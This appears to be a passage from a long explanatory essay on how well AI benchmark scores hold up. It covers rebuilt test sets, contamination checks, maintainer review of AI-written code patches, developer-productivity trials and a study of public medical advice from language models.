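|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which wiped out about five years of progress, but the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

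new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A 10-point lead on the original images therefore predicts an 11-point lead on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images that the team also rebuilt, the slope was 1.69, so the same lead would grow to 17 points.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Chance in drawing the new images could account for about one percentage point. Overfitting to the original images through repeated selection should have hurt the later models most, because they came from more rounds of tuning, yet they lost less. That left the possibility that the new images were slightly harder, despite the effort to match them. When the team built a test set from only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

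A lower score on a rebuilt test isn't evidence of overfitting until someone shows that the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

### New problems in school arithmetic

Scale AI wrote a new version of GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and checked whether it was as hard as the original. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), people wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Others solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets. A newer model that did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K had therefore probably gained something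 from GSM8K's publication.

The largest drops were about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's scored lower on the new problems at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Several lesser-known models near the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard did substantially worse. These drops are large enough to change the order of models that are a few points apart on GSM8K.

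Even the overfitted models could do some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. The strongest models may have avoided overfitting because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because they could solve such problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for that model alone.

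Later that year, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, drew a much stronger conclusion from new questions that were easier to produce. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, changed the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each, and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the variants. In another test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and performance fell by up to 65%. They suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

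Critics objected to both the statistics and the variants. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. It also pointed out that the paper's example problem originally had 62 toys, while its variants have between 100 and 500. The post estimated that the bigger numbers alone would cut a small Phi model's chance of getting that problem's arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%. Across all the problems, the model's measured score dropped by 5.9 points.

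Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that numbers in the variants were larger across the whole dataset. They reran 20 of the models and found a significant change in eight, but it remained significant in only four after they accounted for number size. For two models, they found no explanation except reliance on patterns from training.

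These objections weaken the claim about reasoning more than the evidence for a drop. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of 5 points can easily be statistically insignificant, and the ICLR post found weak evidence of a decline when it considered the models together. But if a model sets up a problem correctly and then gets a three-digit sum wrong, that error isn't evidence that it copied its reasoning.

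The irrelevant clauses have a different fault, which is that some are ambiguous. If the pens question mentioned that six pens had leaked, a model that subtracted them would be making a sensible guess. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test on two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reproduced the original result with all the items included, but found a drastically smaller effect after removing the ambiguous ones. The leading models of late 2026 also rarely failed the newly written prompts of Humanity's First Exam on a single attempt, though they were less reliable across whole families of variants.

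### Giving every model the same training

New questions can reveal memorisation, but because they share the test's format, they can't show how much of a model's lead comes from practice with that format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore gave every model the same practice before testing it.

Researchers compared 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. For the same amount of computing power in training, models from after November 2023 led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all 56 on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

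To check whether practice could produce such a lead, they trained copies of the older models on the same kind of data and compared them with copies that didn't get this training. The trained copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Training both groups further removed the difference.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models' lead on MMLU came from practice with multiple choice and not from memorised answers. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the newer models had no significant lead when the harness compared the probabilities of possible answers without listing them in the prompt. When the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped under both methods. On MMLU, the lead fell from 7 points to less than one when the researchers removed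 the lettered options.

It is debatable how much this result shows about real ability. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as a format, so the newer model's lead may have been real even if equal scores afterwards show that it was easy to reproduce. Someone who uses the newer model without further training still benefits from its extra practice, at least on similar tasks. The result matters most to a company that plans to train a model further on its own data, because the lead it saw on the leaderboard may disappear after that training.

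Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it on the rest. When they tested the models directly, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, so the benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs. After equal training, the average τ was 0.76, which corresponds to agreement on about 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so much of their earlier disagreement probably came from unequal preparation. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and an outside evaluator can't apply the method to a closed model unless its developer offers suitable fine-tuning.

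The choice of training data is another weakness. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that training a small Qwen model on a different set of 1,000 examples moved its MATH-500 score by more than 16 points. They propose reinforcement learning on one solved example, then on the benchmark's own questions. In the second stage, the model gets a reward for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts, so it never sees the answer key. Models trained on half of the questions did almost as well on the other half, which suggests that the gains don't come from contamination.

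In published results, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored it by an average of 27 points. This preparation removed almost all of that lead, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's responses, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported reasoning gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Low baselines could explain part of the drop, because the 27 points come from published scores and Hochlehnert and colleagues had already shown that some published baselines for this model were too low. The preparation itself could also explain part of it, because it is a form of reinforcement learning and may give the base model the same skill that its fine-tuned versions had learned earlier.

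### Dated questions, private questions and memory probes

Few evaluators can retrain the models they compare, so most look for contamination in other ways. One way is to use questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. Ganhotra gives the example of LiveCodeBench, which collects programming problems in time-stamped batches. An evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

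Suppose a model's training cutoff is the end of June, and it solves 70% of the problems published from January to June but 55% of those from July to December. The later problems may be harder. An older model with a training cutoff in the previous December can't have seen either batch, so if its score falls from 50% to 42%, about 8 of the newer model's 15-point drop probably come from difficulty. The remaining 7 points suggest contamination, provided the harder problems affect both models about equally.

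Testing a model on questions published after its training cutoff can't rule out that a gain came from practice with the format, and a new question may closely resemble an old one. If the cutoff is recent, there may be only 30 such questions, which would give the model's score a standard error of about 9 points. If evaluators wait for more questions, the next model's training data may include them.

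Private tests keep the questions out of public training data. Scale AI withheld GSM1k at first, promising to release it by June 2025 or once three open models of different origins reached 95%, whichever came first. But testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Zhang, Da and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on them, but kept back a few extra problems in case they did. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions, and a developer that receives scores repeatedly can still choose a version that scored well by chance.

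A private test is less useful to outsiders when the model's developer holds it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and no details of how it built or checked the test. The score might be sound, but outsiders can't tell whether the gain would hold on questions written by others.

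Memorisation probes look for traces of the questions in the model or its training data. Someone with the training data can search it directly. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to find shared phrases, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Comparing meanings is necessary because a phrase search would miss the problem about the baker.

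An evaluator without access to the training data can still measure how much probability the model gives to a question's exact text. In the GSM1k study, models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to lose more points on the new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.6. A high probability is therefore a useful warning sign, but the correlation is too weak to calculate how much of a particular model's score comes from memorization. A model can also give a high probability to a question it hasn't seen if the question is of a common type. Reciting a benchmark's details when asked, as OpenAI tested with SWE-bench Verified, is stronger evidence that a model has seen them, though a failure to recite them proves little.

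A model that has seen a question before might also have answered it correctly without having seen it. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the coding exercises most and least similar to their training data. Some of that gap could arise because common exercises are easier. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score at launch, and Anthropic disclosed when it released Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some benchmark problems. To compare two models, an evaluator should remove every problem flagged for either one and score both on the rest, so that the scores cover the same questions.

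### Are rankings sturdier than scores?

Hardt argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking, because rankings tend to hold on new data while scores do not. Recht and colleagues' results fit this well. A buyer who required 80% accuracy would have accepted PNASNet on the old images and rejected it on the new ones, but either set would have worked for choosing one of the best classifiers. Hardt's stronger example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

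The ImageNot experiment trained every design on the same new data, and ImageNet's entrants had mostly learned from the same training images. But language models are trained on different and often secret data, and Hardt accepts that this threatens their rankings. The evidence supports this concern. Newer models led on ARC under one question format but not another, some models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k while others scored no lower, and OpenAI's Codex overtook Claude Code when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE.

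Hardt also warns that combining many tasks makes a ranking fragile. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses to it on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then join, and on the third task they beat A but not B. A's average rank becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

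Hardt's rule is therefore a good guide when models are compared on a single task, were equally prepared for it, and score far apart. It is much less reliable for two leading language models a few points apart. Even on the rebuilt ImageNet, the top classifier fell to third, though it had led the eventual winner by only 0.4 points.

To choose between two such models, an evaluator can write new items, check that people find them about as hard as the old ones, and run both models on both sets. With 500 old and 500 new items and scores near 80%, a lead of 3.5 points on the new items is statistically significant. Showing that the lead has shrunk takes more evidence because the leads on both sets are uncertain, so a change of less than about 5 points could be chance.

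## Checking scores against the people who would use the work

New questions usually come with the same kind of grader as the old ones. If that grader ignores something users care about, a model can keep its lead on the new questions and still produce work those users would reject. One way to test for this is to have users regrade the same output.

Software suits this kind of check because open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which code changes to merge. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from such projects but grades patches with tests, which don't check whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions.

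### What the maintainers accepted

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed AI-generated patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR took the patches from Epoch AI's earlier runs of four Claude models and GPT-5.

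The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes. When they requested changes, they said whether the patch didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written. Because nobody had told the agents to write tests, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

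The main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. To check this, METR had the maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. But the 31 patches weren't a random sample, and when OpenAI audited the benchmark's hard tasks, it found many more tests that rejected valid fixes. So the maintainers' scores may be somewhat too low.

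Maintainers' decisions also vary, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68 assumes that they reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. Under the formula for grader errors in code tests, their acceptance rate is then 0.68 × p, where p is the share of patches that are good, so the division gives p. If maintainers sometimes accept bad patches, the result is too high.

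On average, the tests' scores were 24 points higher than the maintainers' normalised scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without normalisation, the gap was 35 points. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after normalisation.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the 68% is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, which could put the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points, still large at the low end. Error in the baseline can't change the order of the models, because METR divided all their scores by the same number.

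METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were still about half their scores on the tests, so maintainers' fussiness over final details didn't cause most of the gap.

### Similar test scores, different code

The three newest models got nearly the same scores on the tests, but the maintainers' grades showed a clearer difference between them. METR converted both sets of grades into 50% time horizons, using the time a person would need for each task.

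| Model | Reviewed patches that had passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests but ties for last when scored by the maintainers. The exact minutes aren't reliable, because METR had to extrapolate beyond the narrow range of task lengths in SWE-bench Verified. But the maintainers' reasons are consistent with GPT-5's lower ranking, as METR found it substantially weaker than Anthropic's models at code quality.

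The reasons also show changes between Claude models that the tests missed. Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work because many of the extra passes were poor code. Sonnet 4.5 then gained little on the tests, but its code quality improved. The test scores therefore show a clear gain followed by a small one, while the maintainers saw roughly the opposite.

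METR's finding about the pace of progress is much weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the tests' scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the 95% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis is limited to models that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5. It reverses on scikit-learn, where the maintainers' scores rose 12 points a year faster. Five models are too few to establish a trend. The gap in the level of the scores, by contrast, appeared in all three projects.

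### First drafts and finished work

The agents had one attempt, while human contributors can revise a patch after review and resubmit it. Most of the human patches merged into these projects presumably went through some revision. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults in style and convention. The study measures how often a maintainer would merge an agent's first draft. A company whose engineers send patches back for correction would want to know how many rounds that takes, since a model with poor first drafts might still do well if it responds to comments.

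METR lists other limits. It used one scaffold, the issues were old, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks that normally accompany a patch. The maintainers might have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and exaggerated the gap. The newest model tested, Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the acceptance rates don't describe current models.

In a smaller study from August 2025, METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's reviewers examined 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

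All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had faults in their documentation. Formatting faults were about as common in the patches that passed (75%) as in those that failed (73%). Four patches is a very small sample, and both projects are large and mature, with strict rules that a short script for one person's use wouldn't need to meet.

The reviewers estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. The tests therefore overstated how much of the work was finished. But the merge decision understated how much of it was useful, because a patch that gets zero for mergeability could still save a maintainer much of an hour, provided that understanding someone else's code doesn't use up the time saved.

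### Tasks that need judgement

METR's update of November 2026 extends the comparison to work that tests can't grade. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. Public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

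METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from each other, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

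To test models on work that needs judgement, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. That is probably too harsh on the newest models, because the same article says METR rated the work of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

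These results show that models are weaker at judgement-heavy tasks, but they don't show that models are improving more slowly at them. METR measures progress on these tasks with verbal grades from its staff, and measures time horizons in hours. There is no way to compare a move from clearly below the bar to just above it with a tenfold longer horizon. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on judgement-heavy tasks to remain hard to establish.

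### Does training on checkable answers explain the gap?

The usual explanation is that developers train models most heavily on tasks a program can check, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works only if a program can mark the model's attempts. A program cannot easily mark the choice of a research direction, for example, because people disagree about what counts as a good answer and the results may take months to arrive. Benchmark makers also prefer tasks that a program can mark, so benchmark scores would rise faster than the quality of work in general.

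Some evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but found no speed-up on a fourth, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. Models tested on WeirdML had no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. It also had no comparable measure for the hard-to-check tasks that the explanation is about.

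A reward based only on tests would explain only part of what METR's maintainer study found. It would explain why code quality lagged behind test results, but not why GPT-5 and Opus 4 differed so much in quality when they passed the tests about equally often, or why most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement was in quality. Developers evidently have ways to train for good code, and use them to different degrees.

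OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform on the company's own research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate of success without human help was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. These figures are even harder to reconcile with the idea that checkability is the main factor. If it were, one would expect the reverse, because a program can measure whether serving code is fast and gives the right output, whereas someone watching a training run has to judge whether an odd-looking curve matters. Differences in difficulty between the two jobs may outweigh any effect of checkability.

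The same figures suggest that success on benchmarks carries over only partly to real work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention, up from 23% in March. Under METR's logistic curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon should succeed on 79% to 90% of three-hour tasks, depending on the slope. The comparison is rough, because the models may differ and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about why.

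The explanation is probably right about where the fastest gains came from, but it assumes that how easily a task can be checked is fixed. METR suggested in 2025 that if model judges can provide useful rewards for qualities such as clear documentation, developers can train on those qualities too, and the gap may not last. Evaluators can likewise try to write the users' standard into the grader.

### Building the maintainers' standard into a grader

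The coding company Cognition has tried this with FrontierCode. More than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means for those projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The graders use tests, rubrics and other automatic checks to assess whether the code works and whether the model wrote useful tests, changed only what it needed to, and followed the project's style.

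Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest get a weighted total of the rubric items, the same mixture of full marks and partial credit that Bank-World uses. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, but this is a relative figure and leaves out false fails, which strict criteria can increase.

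Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what the model should work out from the code without being told. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent will fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose instructions specify which features to leave out and exactly how much faster the new program must be.

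| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Anthropic reported a higher score on version 2.0, 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

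The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28. Adding blockers would lower every score, since a patch has to clear them all, but that alone wouldn't widen the gap this much. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, 43% more of them would turn a score s into about s^1.43, leaving Opus with 42% and Kimi with 31%. The new tasks must therefore require something that the top two models do much better than the rest, perhaps inferring what the user wanted or handling larger changes. With 100 tasks, the size of the main set in the first version, the 2.7-point gap between the top two would be well within chance.

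Cognition is ranking its own model, SWE-2, on its own benchmark. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company made SWE-2 from Kimi K3 by further reinforcement learning, which raised the score on FrontierCode 1.1 by 5.8 points. SWE-2 fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, but it led Kimi K3 by 6.2 points on the new tasks. The gain from training therefore held up, and the fall in rank probably reflects weaknesses SWE-2 shares with Kimi K3 rather than overfitting to version 1.1. This is also modest evidence that reinforcement learning can improve more than a model's ability to pass tests.

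FrontierCode 2.0 scores are weighted, and the benchmark's standard is in some ways stricter than a real merge decision, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of a model's patches. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because review had found subtle edge cases. One of Cognition's automated audits found a security hole in a project's merged code. A model that reproduced the real developer's patch might therefore lose points.

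The maintainers wrote the criteria in advance, so the benchmark will also miss any fault that none of them foresaw, and such faults may become more common as developers train their models to meet criteria of this kind. A fixed rubric for a submitted patch doesn't test how the model would respond to a reviewer's objections, or whether the code will still be easy to change in two years. The standard comes from leading open-source projects, and a company that needs a quick internal tool may care much less about style and more about cost.

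The company could check how well the benchmark fits its needs by repeating METR's design on a small scale. Its engineers would do a blind review of a few dozen patches from each model, including some that passed the benchmark and some that failed. Adding the company's own past patches would show how often the engineers reject work they had once accepted. The company could also let each model revise its rejected patches once, a step METR's study left out.

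## Checking scores against results in actual use

A merged patch shows that a maintainer found the code good enough to keep, but not that anyone finished the work sooner. Studies of actual use have to measure a result outside the benchmark, such as how long a job took or where a storm went. Test designers call a score's ability to predict such results predictive validity. The evidence so far is mixed. Some high-scoring models gave their users little or no help, while gains in other fields led to results that experts had sought for decades.

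### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to use no AI at all.

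Across 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, allowing AI made the work 19% slower. Almost everyone had expected the opposite.

| Estimate | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes (95% interval 102 to 139) |

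The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, so they weren't bad at estimating in general. They misjudged only the effect of AI, and still did so after using it for the whole study. A user's impression that a new model saves time is therefore weak evidence that it does.

A simple calculation shows how a capable model can slow someone down. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, the model produces usable work with probability q, and prompting, waiting and checking take c minutes whether or not it succeeds. A developer who tries the model first and falls back on doing the task by hand needs on average:

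expected time = c + (1 − q) × T

This is less than T only if c is less than q × T. With a 40% chance of success on a two-hour task, the model saves time only if the developer spends less than 48 minutes working with it. Someone who knows the code well has a smaller T, so the model can save them less time. This fits the finding that developers slowed down more on tasks they were more familiar with. The developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

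A benchmark estimates only q, the model's success rate. If model A's success rate is 10 points higher than model B's, A saves the developer an average of 12 more minutes than B on a two-hour task. If A's patches also take 12 minutes longer to check, the developer gains nothing from the higher score.

Earlier experiments had found that AI made developers faster, by 56% in one case. But in that experiment, developers wrote a very basic web server to pass tests they could see, which requires no knowledge of an existing project. Becker and colleagues don't claim that their result extends to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think a large speed-up is quite possible. Their result also comes from only 16 developers, and its confidence interval nearly includes zero.

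### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time returning developers took on tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

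METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial was losing the people who expected AI to help them most. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

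Surveys avoid these problems but rely on the same kind of impressions that were wrong in the first trial. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would cut the time for a task by 67%. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. The surveys and trials also covered different people and tools, so the effect of current tools on developers' speed remains quite uncertain.

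Comparing two models is easier in one respect, because nobody has to work without AI. A company could randomly assign one of the models to each task a developer does. But a precise comparison would need many tasks. With 246 tasks, METR's confidence interval extended about 18 percentage points on either side of its estimate. Narrowing that to 5 points would take more than 3,000 tasks if their times varied as much.

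### Medical advice to the public

Members of the public who ask a model about their symptoms usually can't recognise bad work as the experts in the developer trial could. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 UK adults on ten medical scenarios, including one about a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

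Each participant used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or belonged to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. When the models were given the full scenarios without a participant involved, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

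Two problems explain most of the fall from 95% to about a third. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations with participants, often because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, participants failed to pick out the relevant suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

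| Assistance | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one to a participant | Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control group | | | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Llama 3 ranks first in the first column, Command R+ in the second and GPT-4o in the third. The differences in the last two columns are within the margins of error, so the trial doesn't prove that the ranking reversed. But someone who chose Llama 3 for its near-perfect result alone would have seen no benefit.

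Bean and colleagues also checked whether standard tests could have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, and compared the models' scores with participants' results for each scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases models scored above 80% on MedQA while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of this could be noise, since the ten scenarios had only about 24 questions each. With just three models, the comparison is also better evidence of which scenarios went well than of whether MedQA ranks models correctly.

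Replacing the participants with language models playing patients didn't solve the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results also varied much less than people's, and their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to the human scores. A simulated patient probably describes symptoms more completely than a worried person would, which removes a difficulty the test should include.

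The trial took place in autumn 2024, so its percentages don't describe current models. A newer model might ask better questions before it answers, but a higher MedQA score can't establish whether it does so with real users. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with people before any public release.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Other benchmarks use tasks meant to be closer to real work. *GDPval* (2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that experts in 44 occupations devised from their own work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. In both, people compare the AI's output with a professional's, yet the same model scores 85% on GDPval and 6% on the Remote Labor Index.

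| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Counts as a success | Expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | Evaluators judge it at least as good as the freelancer's |
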